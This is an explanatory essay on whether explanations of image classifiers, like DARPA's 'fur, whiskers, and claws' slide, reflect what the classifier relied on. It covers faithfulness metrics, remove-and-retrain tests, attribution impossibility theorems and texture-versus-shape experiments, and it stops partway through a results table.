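# Can a person check whether an AI classifier relied on the features it names, such as fur, whiskers or claws?

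## What the sentence "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" claims

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to users. Much of their work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes, such as cat, dog or ship. A classifier normally returns a class and a number, but no reason. Researchers have built many methods that supply a reason, some of them in everyday words. Such a reason is easy to understand and to compare with the photograph, but it is much harder to find out whether it correctly describes how the classifier chose the class.

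### A slide from 2016

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme on explainable AI. The programme's manager, David Gunning, had presented the idea a month earlier in New York, at a workshop of IJCAI, an international AI conference. One of his slides compared two systems. The "today" system receives a photograph and returns "This is a cat (p = .93)", where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The "tomorrow" system returns "This is a cat: It has fur, whiskers, and claws", then the words "It has this feature" and a small image patch. Gunning (2017) reused the slide in a progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and Gunning and Aha reprinted it in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* to illustrate the programme's concept.

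A user with a task stands next to each system. Today's user has six questions. Two are about a single output ("Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"). The other four are about the system in general, and ask when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Tomorrow's user has an answer to each, from "I understand why" to "I know why you erred". The slides that Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed to would-be applicants in August contain all these questions and answers, but not the cat.

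DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives the example of an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, when many are false alarms. The analyst needs to understand why the algorithm recommended an item, where the algorithm is strong and weak, and how it will behave in future. These are all facts about the algorithm, whereas learning that a cat has whiskers does not tell someone when a cat classifier will fail.

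### Four claims

Taken literally, the slide's sentence is about an animal. It contains no "because" and does not mention the classifier. But it stands where the answer to "Why did you do that?" ought to stand, so a listener will probably hear more in it than the words contain. At least four claims are in play:

- The features are present: fur, whiskers and claws are in the photograph.
- The features are distinctive: they tell cats apart from the alternatives.
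- The classifier relied on them: its output depended causally on the fur, whiskers and claws.
- Nothing else important is missing from the list.

Anyone who looks at the picture can check whether it shows fur, whiskers and claws, and sometimes it doesn't show all three. Cats keep their claws retracted much of the time, so many cat photographs show no claws. "It has claws" is then true of the cat, but the picture doesn't show it, and a careful viewer would suspect that the sentence just lists what cats have in general.

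Checking whether the features are distinctive takes some knowledge of animals, but still no access to the classifier. The sentence does badly on this check, because dogs, foxes, rabbits and rats also have fur, whiskers and claws. The list rules out ships and goldfish but not the animals most likely to be confused with a cat. Slit pupils would help rule out dogs, though not foxes. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) requires an explanation of a label both to fit the particular image and to separate the class from others. Its example is the western grebe, a water bird. A caption that mentions a large bird on water with a white neck and a black back describes the grebe correctly, but it fits a Laysan albatross equally well. The grebe's red eye tells the two apart.

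Looking at the photograph and knowing about cats can't establish whether the classifier relied on the named features. Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph of a cat on a sofa a .93 probability of showing a cat. One depends heavily on the whiskers. The other depends on the sofa, because most cats in its training photographs were indoors. The slide's sentence describes the photograph equally well in both cases, but it is a true account of only the first classifier. To tell them apart, a person has to intervene by changing the photograph or the model and seeing whether the output changes.

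An explanation can also be right about the model and wrong about the world. "It is on a sofa" could be an excellent explanation of the second classifier, but it is no reason to believe that an animal is a cat. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, a 2026 paper on models used in science, argues that checking whether an explanation correctly describes a model does not show how the phenomenon itself works.

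The claim that nothing important is missing is probably the hardest to settle. If hiding the whiskers lowers the probability from .93 to .80, the classifier did rely on them, but most of its confidence must come from something else. A tester knows to hide the whiskers because the sentence names them, but may not think to hide the sofa, which it doesn't mention. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that different explanation methods often give very different accounts of the same prediction. Whoever picks the method can therefore produce an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides important information.

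Nearly everything DARPA wanted for its users depends on these last two claims. A user who knows that the classifier relies on whiskers can guess that it will do worse on a cat photographed from behind, and one who knows that it relies on the sofa can guess that it will do worse on a cat in a field. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this a general principle, that a good account of a model should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

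### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, each recording the brightness of one colour at one point. The simplest image classifier calculates a score for each class by multiplying every number by a weight, adding up the results, and adding a fixed offset. Each class has its own set of weights.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) work through a toy image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the offset is 1.1:

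(0.2 × 56) + (−0.5 × 231) + (0.1 × 24) + (2.0 × 2) + 1.1 = −96.8

The weights for "dog" give the same four pixels a score of 437.9, so between these two classes, the classifier labels the image a dog. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers instead of four, so a classifier with ten classes needs 30,720 weights and ten offsets.

A further step usually turns these raw scores into probabilities. The standard formula raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides by the sum over all classes:

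p(cat) = e^s(cat) / (e^s(cat) + e^s(dog) + …)

People use "score" for both the raw total and the probability. With only two classes, a probability of .93 means that the raw score for "cat" is about 2.6 higher than the one for "dog". If whiskers add the same amount to both raw scores, the difference stays the same, and so does the probability. A feature that cats and dogs share, such as the whiskers in the slide's sentence, can therefore raise the raw cat score without helping to decide between the two classes.

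This arithmetic has no step for whiskers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the right classes tend to get the highest scores. The labels contain the word "cat" but no list of parts. Any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label can acquire weight, even if a person wouldn't think of it as belonging to the class. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a set of notes on an earlier run of the Stanford course, gives the example of a "ship" class whose score rises with the amount of blue at the sides of the image. The blue is presumably water. In a lecture at the University of Michigan, Johnson (2022) displayed the weights that produce the "horse" score as a picture, which showed a horse with two heads, probably because some training horses face left and others right, and one set of weights has to serve for both.

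Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many such steps. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small area of the image and passes on the result, typically after replacing negative values with zero. Units in each later layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies across the whole image, and its activation at a given point is the size of its output there. In the usual description, which Gunning also gave on his slides, early layers respond to simple shapes, later ones to more complex structures, and the last ones to abstract concepts. There may be a unit in the middle layers that detects whiskers, but nothing in the training requires one, and the information about whiskers could equally well be spread over hundreds of units that also respond to grass stems and scratches. The bird classifier that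 Hendricks and colleagues used reduces each photograph to 8,192 unlabeled numbers before it chooses among 200 species.

Many older AI systems reasoned by logical inference over symbols that people could more or less read, according to DARPA's call, and a printout of the steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. If such a system used a rule about whiskers, the rule contained the word. Machine learning produced much better results but lost that advantage. Fred Kennedy, who directed another DARPA office, said in a conference panel discussion that the features inside such networks have "very little to do with how humans identify things", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA official* (2018). His offhand remark is sweeping, but it seems fair as a warning against assuming that a network's units match words.

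### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for this problem, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates the two, which earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", meaning what actually produced the output. "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" is highly plausible, but its faithfulness is unknown until somebody tests the classifier.

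An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model actually reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse for that judge than no explanation.

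They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that if users perform better with explanations, this does not prove the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting parts of the text. When the classifier is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. This is a problem for DARPA's programme, which planned to measure explanations largely by their effect on users.

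*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces part of the problem to the listener. People interpret a model's explanation much as they would a person's conduct, and read into it reasons and intentions that may not match the causal chain in the model. That would explain how people get four claims from a list of body parts.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since an explanation short enough to be useful has to drop some detail. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. How to measure those degrees is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

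### Red eyes and filter 2

Some explanations are not meant to be faithful in this sense. Hendricks and colleagues, who built a system that writes sentences about birds, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

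That is a sensible choice for a birdwatcher who wants to learn what a grebe looks like. But the word "because" can mislead someone who wants to know whether to rely on the classifier, since it can introduce either a reason to believe the label or a cause of the label, and the two examples use it in different senses. DARPA's analyst would need an explanation that gives the cause, as an introspective explanation does, in the kind of words a justification uses. Such an explanation may not always exist, since filter 2 may not respond to anything that has a name.

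DARPA seems to have been aware of the gap. Its call mentions the work of Hendricks and colleagues as a promising direction, in which a second network is trained to generate explanations "without explicitly identifying" the features of the first. Elsewhere it suggests that story generation might help to "rationalize" plausible explanations. DARPA was thus ready to fund methods that don't check whether a classifier relied on the features named, even though the programme promised "I understand why".

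Heatmaps and image patches are also common in this field. A heatmap is a picture that marks the regions an explanation method rates as important to the output, and the image patch on Gunning's slide is similar. A heatmap avoids the problem of names, but a bright spot on a cat's muzzle could mean that the whiskers, the nose or the texture of the fur mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered, and so as something to test.

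A vision-language model is trained on images and text together and can match the two or answer questions about an image. A person can ask it what animal is in a photograph and then ask why, and the reply may look much like the slide from 2016. The label and the reason now come from one model instead of two, which might help, but fluent text is not evidence that it does. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Javadov et al., 2026) tests such replies by comparing a model's reported dependence on one kind of input, such as the image, with what the model does when that input is removed.

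## What it means for a stated reason to be true of a model

The claim that a classifier relied on whiskers is about how it would score pictures it was not shown. It could mean that the score would have been lower without the whiskers, or that it would have been just as high with only the whiskers. Researchers have turned such claims into formulas, which can give conflicting results for the same explanation. An invented classifier, simple enough to work through by hand, shows how.

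The classifier detects four features, which are fur, whiskers, claws and a sofa, and computes its cat score as follows:

score = 0.10 + 0.20 (if there is fur) + 0.60 (if there are whiskers or a sofa, or both)

Claws add nothing, and a picture with both whiskers and a sofa gets the 0.60 only once, so a picture with all four features scores 0.90. Suppose that any score above 0.50 counts as a cat, and that the system gives the explanation on DARPA's slide: "It has fur, whiskers, and claws". Even though we know the classifier's whole rule, it is not obvious whether this explanation is a true account of it.

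### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measures for text classifiers whose explanations are sets of highlighted words. Both can also be used for images. Let s(x) be the predicted class's score for input x, and let R be the set of features the explanation names.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

One can test a stated reason by removing the features it names and measuring how far the model's confidence score falls. A large fall means the features influenced the output. A rise means the model became more confident without them, which would be strange if they were its reason.

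sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Sufficiency is the fall in score when you remove everything except the named features. The name is confusing, because a good explanation has low sufficiency, ideally zero or less.

The cat sentence does perfectly on sufficiency, because the score stays at 0.90 (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60) when only fur, whiskers and claws are left. It does much worse on comprehensiveness. Removing those three features lowers the score by only 0.20, to 0.70 (0.10 + 0.60), because the sofa is still there and is enough by itself to add the 0.60. The classifier still labels the picture a cat.

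Whiskers and the sofa are redundant in this picture because the classifier needs only one of them. Redundancy causes much of the trouble in testing explanations, as a few alternatives to the sentence show.

| Features named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, whiskers, claws | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fur, whiskers | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fur, sofa | 0.20 | 0 |
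| Fur, whiskers, sofa | 0.80 | 0 |

This classifier doesn't use claws, but dropping them from the sentence changes neither number, so an explanation can include some unused features without penalty. "It has fur and is on a sofa" does exactly as well as "It has fur and whiskers", though a person would probably accept only the one about whiskers as a reason. Only the list with both whiskers and sofa brings the score down to its minimum of 0.10.

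With real classifiers the numbers are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how large a fall to expect. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared each method with removing words at random. On film reviews, one of their seven datasets, they removed between 1 and 50 per cent of the words, starting with the words each method ranked as most important. The average fall was 0.058 for a random order and 0.129 for attention weights, which a network computes internally to weight the words it reads. It was 0.187 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Yet the attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence, which illustrates the gap between plausibility and faithfulness described in the previous section.

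### Fur or whiskers?

Suppose the explanation has room for one feature only. Is "It has fur" or "It has whiskers" the truer account of the invented classifier?

Removing the fur lowers the score by 0.20, while removing the whiskers doesn't change it, because of the sofa. Fur is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But whiskers are better by sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.60, to 0.30, when only the fur is left in the picture, and by just 0.20, to 0.70, when only the whiskers are left. Both answers seem right, since removing the fur would have changed this photograph's score, even though the whiskers alone are nearly enough to produce the label.

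Some explanations give each feature a weight instead of just listing features, as a heatmap does for the regions of a picture. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for these. Here φ is the list of weights and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The product φ·I is the fall in score that the weights predict for the change. When a change only removes features, the predicted fall is the sum of their weights. The tester squares the difference between the predicted and actual falls and averages the squares over many changes, so a perfect result is zero.

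Which of two explanations has the lower infidelity can depend on which features the tester removes, even when the classifier, photograph and formula stay the same. Suppose explanation A of the cat photograph gives fur a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero, while explanation B gives fur 0.20, whiskers 0.30, the sofa 0.30 and claws zero. If the tester removes one feature at a time, with equal probability, A predicts every result correctly and has an infidelity of 0. B predicts a fall of 0.30 when the whiskers or the sofa is removed, but the score doesn't change in either case, so B's infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.045. If the tester instead always removes the whiskers and the sofa together, the score falls by 0.60, as B predicts, so B's infidelity is 0. A predicts no fall, so its infidelity is 0.36.

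Yeh and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage. They prove that several well-known explanation methods each give the best weights for some choice of changes. For very small changes to one feature at a time, the best weights approach the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For another choice, they are Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Explanation B gives the Shapley values for the cat photograph. Half the orders add the whiskers before the sofa, so the whiskers get half of the 0.60. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, because the neighbours of a missing pixel reveal most of what it showed.

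### What does the explanation assert?

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) try to explain why measures of faithfulness conflict. They describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

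Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single comparison. For comprehensiveness, the named features are removed and a fall in the model's score counts in favour of the explanation, while for sufficiency everything else is removed and a fall counts against it. Infidelity measures how accurately the explanation's weights predict changes in the score, averaged over many comparisons. Faithfulness correlation also tests whether the weights match falls in score, but it combines the results as a correlation. If every weight were ten times too large, the correlation would therefore be unchanged, but the infidelity result would be much worse.

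Shanklin and colleagues also construct a case with four features, one model and three explanations in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their model, so the conflict doesn't come from features counteracting one another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness conflict mainly because they test different claims. They reject two other explanations as the main one, that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is and that the measures are imperfect readings of a single quantity. All eight measures check an explanation against the scores the model gives, so they share a standard of accuracy. But they define different quantities, so measuring more carefully would not make them agree. A list of features can't be judged for accuracy until somebody specifies what it claims.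 "Fur, whiskers, and claws" might mean that the score depends on these features, or that these features would be enough to produce it. Faithfulness is "incompletely specified" until somebody says which. That choice has to be based on how the explanation will be used, and Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

Others take the conflicts as a sign that the measures don't work. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls their consistency questionable. It cites a finding that explanations can score best on one measure, the share of words one must delete before the decision flips, and worst on another, sufficiency. It also says such measures don't suit explanations written in ordinary language. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, nevertheless adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to sentences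 about images. The results did not necessarily agree with another measure, which compares the inputs that matter to the answer with those that matter to the sentence.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) give the most direct evidence against fidelity measures in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They tested four measures on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. Because anyone can follow the path through a tree, they treated the pixels on that path, weighted by a standard formula, as a perfect explanation. A sound measure should give that explanation a perfect score. They trained one tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background. On 2,000 further images, the three measures for which 1 is perfect averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. The fourth, infidelity, for which 0 is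 perfect, averaged 6.0 and ranged up to 481. They concluded that the measures are too unreliable for real use.

Part of this result looks like the mismatch that Shanklin and colleagues describe. The weights measure how useful each pixel was for sorting the training images, not how much the output changes when someone blacks out that pixel. Region Perturbation, the measure that averaged 0.22, is the average fall in output as regions are removed, and a perfect explanation would not necessarily score 1. In the cat example, no explanation can have a comprehensiveness above 0.80.

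A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues repeated the test with textured backgrounds, on which a blacked-out pixel looks out of place. The first two averages dropped to 0.30 and 0.49, and infidelity rose into the tens of millions. (They report that all four measures got worse, but the average for Region Perturbation rose slightly, to 0.23.) So the quality of the altered images probably matters a good deal, regardless of the explanation.

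The two views are partly compatible. In the choice between fur and whiskers, the measures disagree even though every number is exact, so unreliable measurement can't fully explain the disagreement. But a tester who has decided exactly what "whiskers" is supposed to mean as a stated reason can still measure it badly.

### Taking the whiskers out of a photograph

In the invented example, a tester removes a feature by changing a "yes" to a "no". Photographs don't list features this way, so the tester has to edit the image. To remove the whiskers, a tester could put a grey box over the muzzle, but that would also hide the nose and mouth. Blurring the muzzle would spoil the texture of the fur. Painting the whiskers out by hand is slow, but it is closer to what "remove" suggests because the result looks like a cat without whiskers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022),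 a review, describes two other options, inserting values taken from real data and having a generative model fill the gap. However, a generative model might well fill it with more whiskers.

The main worry is that the altered picture no longer resembles anything in the training data. Suppose the invented classifier never saw a grey box in training, and its score happens to drop by 0.30 whenever a picture contains one. Covering the claws with a grey box then lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60. Claws now count as a better explanation than fur did under comprehensiveness, although they add nothing to the score.

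In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68 per cent of test images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged images were unlike any it had learned from.

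Hooker and colleagues built a test on this, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does after random removal. Three common methods that produce a single heatmap did no better than random removal.

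Retraining brings back the problem of redundancy, though. Suppose a classifier relies on whiskers alone, but nearly every cat with visible whiskers in its training photographs sits on a sofa. If researchers remove the whiskers from all the photographs and train again, the new classifier will learn to use the sofa. Accuracy will hardly fall, so whiskers will look unimportant, although the original classifier depended on nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one explained, and that accuracy may stay high until every redundant feature is removed. They suggest removing more and more of the image to see where accuracy suddenly drops.

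Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way for information to survive removal. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive weights first, so pixels with negative weights remain. Whiskers could be among these if they raise the raw score for "dog" more than the raw score for "cat", because they then lower the probability of "cat" and a correct explanation gives them a negative weight. The retrained network can then use the whiskers to recognise the cat, which makes the explanation look worse than it is.

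Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They also suggest retraining only the last layer of the original network, which is about a hundred times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the network unchanged. This seems to be an improvement, but a test that keeps features, like sufficiency, can miss other features the classifier relied on. An explanation that keeps the whiskers can pass even if the classifier also used the sofa.

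Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question whether unrealistic inputs spoil the test as Hooker and colleagues suppose. They argue that if a particular trained model's score falls when a tester replaces some features, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall. A model that had seen grey boxes in training might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model. By this reasoning, covering the claws really does lower the invented classifier's score by 0.30.

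When a tester covers an animal's claws with a grey box, the classifier's reaction may depend mostly on the random numbers with which training began, or on settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues object that people who hear that claws mattered will assume that the classifier learned something about claws from its training photographs. They imagine a model that learns to judge single words as positive or negative. If a tester replaces the word with a blank symbol, every explanation depends on the model's score for that symbol, which never appeared in the training data.

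Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with most of the words removed at random, so that the model learns to handle gaps. On six sets of texts, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It helps a developer who is about to train a classifier, but not an outsider who wants to check a finished one. Researchers can also avoid the problem by building artificial images in which they control every feature.

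### What weights cannot establish

Testing every feature by removing it takes many runs of a model, and many users would rather use feature attribution, the general name for methods that assign a weight to each feature of an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular of these methods can fail completely to show which features a model relied on.

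Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature weights add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over a baseline, meaning one or more reference inputs, such as the training data or an all-black image. "Complete" here doesn't mean that an explanation leaves nothing out. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

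Explanation B of the cat photograph is complete with an empty picture as the baseline, because its weights (0.20 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.30) add up to 0.80, the difference between the model's output for the photograph (0.90) and for the empty picture (0.10). Yet it gives whiskers a weight of 0.30, even though hiding only the whiskers does not change the model's output. The theorem shows how general this kind of failure is.

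It needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that interests the user.
- The possible models are varied enough. For any behaviour within that small range, they must include models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces, joined at kinks, elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

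Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its weight for the feature. For example, the model's score might rise steeply as the whiskers get brighter, or it might stay the same. The weight also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, at the baseline, so one can change the model there to produce the desired weight without changing its behaviour near the input.

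A user who sees only the weight therefore can't tell the two models apart. The theorem states this in terms of a test for some behaviour, such as "the score ignores this feature". Specificity is the test's guaranteed chance of accepting the statement when it is true, and sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of rejecting it when it is false in the way the user has in mind. For every test that uses only the weights:

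specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each and reaches this limit. So without further knowledge of the model, a weight of zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores a feature, and a positive weight doesn't show that more of the feature would raise the score.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods might do better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising the feature would raise the output. Simpler methods based on the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker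 evidence about something the size of a cat's whiskers, although the theorem also covers groups of features.

Another impossibility arises when features are redundant. If whiskers and sofas nearly always appear together, training might produce one classifier that relies on the whiskers and another, equally accurate, that relies on the sofa. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across all equally good models, and always place one feature of a pair above the other. A faithful ranking has to put whiskers first for one classifier and the sofa first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. An explanation of a classifier may therefore stop being true when its developer retrains it, even if its accuracy stays the same.

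Neither theorem implies that reliance is unknowable. If a model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input, though hiding a cat's whiskers isn't a small change. The theorems also don't affect tests that run the model on altered inputs and look at the scores, as is done to compute comprehensiveness.

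Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs such a tester would need. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, and the tester wants to know whether altering one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Testing n random values never gives a false alarm, and the chance of catching a real effect is at least:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change of 5 per cent in the feature and an effect of 1 per cent, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. Ten features that may act in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Even a tiny colour picture contains thousands of numbers, so nobody can try every combination, and a tester has to decide in advance which few changes to test.

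## Experiments that alter photographs to find what classifiers use

Fur is mostly a texture, a pattern that looks much the same all over a surface, whereas whiskers and claws are small shapes. Whether whiskers could have decided the label of one photograph depends on whether image classifiers respond to shapes at all. They might respond mainly to textures, or to something people have no word for. Researchers have tried to find out by altering hundreds or thousands of photographs and recording how the labels change.

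### A cat with an elephant's skin

Most of these experiments concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are built from the filters described earlier. CNNs could still classify pictures that kept their textures but lost their overall layout, and they did badly on sketches. These results didn't fit the usual account, in which CNNs build up from simple shapes to whole objects.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used a method called style transfer to merge a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. The method keeps adjusting an image until a network's responses to it match both the spatial layout of the network's responses to the cat and the overall statistics of its responses to the skin,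 regardless of where in the picture those occur. The result has the outline of a cat and the grey, wrinkled surface of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave the original cat photograph a 71.1 per cent probability of showing a tabby cat. It gave the merged picture a 63.9 per cent probability of showing an Indian elephant, and its top three classes included no cat.

They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, using only source images that all four CNNs they tested had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Of the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of ResNet-50's. The other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

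Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They suspected that the training task caused this, because textures alone are often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, still had the right class among its top five for 70.0 per cent of the photographs, against 92.9 per cent for a normal ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. It followed shape rather than texture in 81 per cent of cases, so the bias can't be a fixed property of this kind of network.

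If this reading were right, an explanation that names fur might be fair for a typical cat classifier, but one that names whiskers and claws would be doubtful.

### Objections to the merged pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design:

- The "texture" in the merged pictures is not only texture. It brings colours and pieces of outline with it, so a network that follows it may be responding to those.
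- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs add up evidence from all over an image, which gives the texture's class an advantage.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A study by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, suggests that many of the pictures are simply hard to read. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of images and measured how far the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the merged pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shape and only 0.29 on texture. Networks struggled too. When CNNs could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape's class for an average of 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture's class for 21 per cent, which leaves about three-quarters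 where they named neither. (Geirhos and colleagues did note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.)

The percentages also don't show how much a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets the shape right in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent has the same "shape bias", 80 per cent, as one that gets the shape right in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent.

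They built a replacement with separate pictures for shape and for texture, taken from 20 classes that people can recognise from one of the two alone, such as hourglasses and strawberries. Instead of counting correct labels, they look at where the right class stands in the network's full ranking and average 1/rank over the pictures, which gives one number for shape (S) and one for texture (T). Then:

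texture preference = T / (S + T)

For an ordinary ResNet-50 this is 0.49, nearly even, compared with 0.77 on the merged pictures. The new classes are easy cases by design, so 0.49 may not hold for cats. But much of the well-known bias seems to come from the way the merged pictures were made.

Researchers still use merged pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks classify them mostly by texture, while networks trained with help from text rely more on shape.

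### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict altogether. They took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 16 everyday categories with 50 photographs each, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the form of parts, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
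- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 0.2 seconds. This time they chose from written category names instead of icons, and could also click "not clear". The table shows what percentage of their normal accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

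| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
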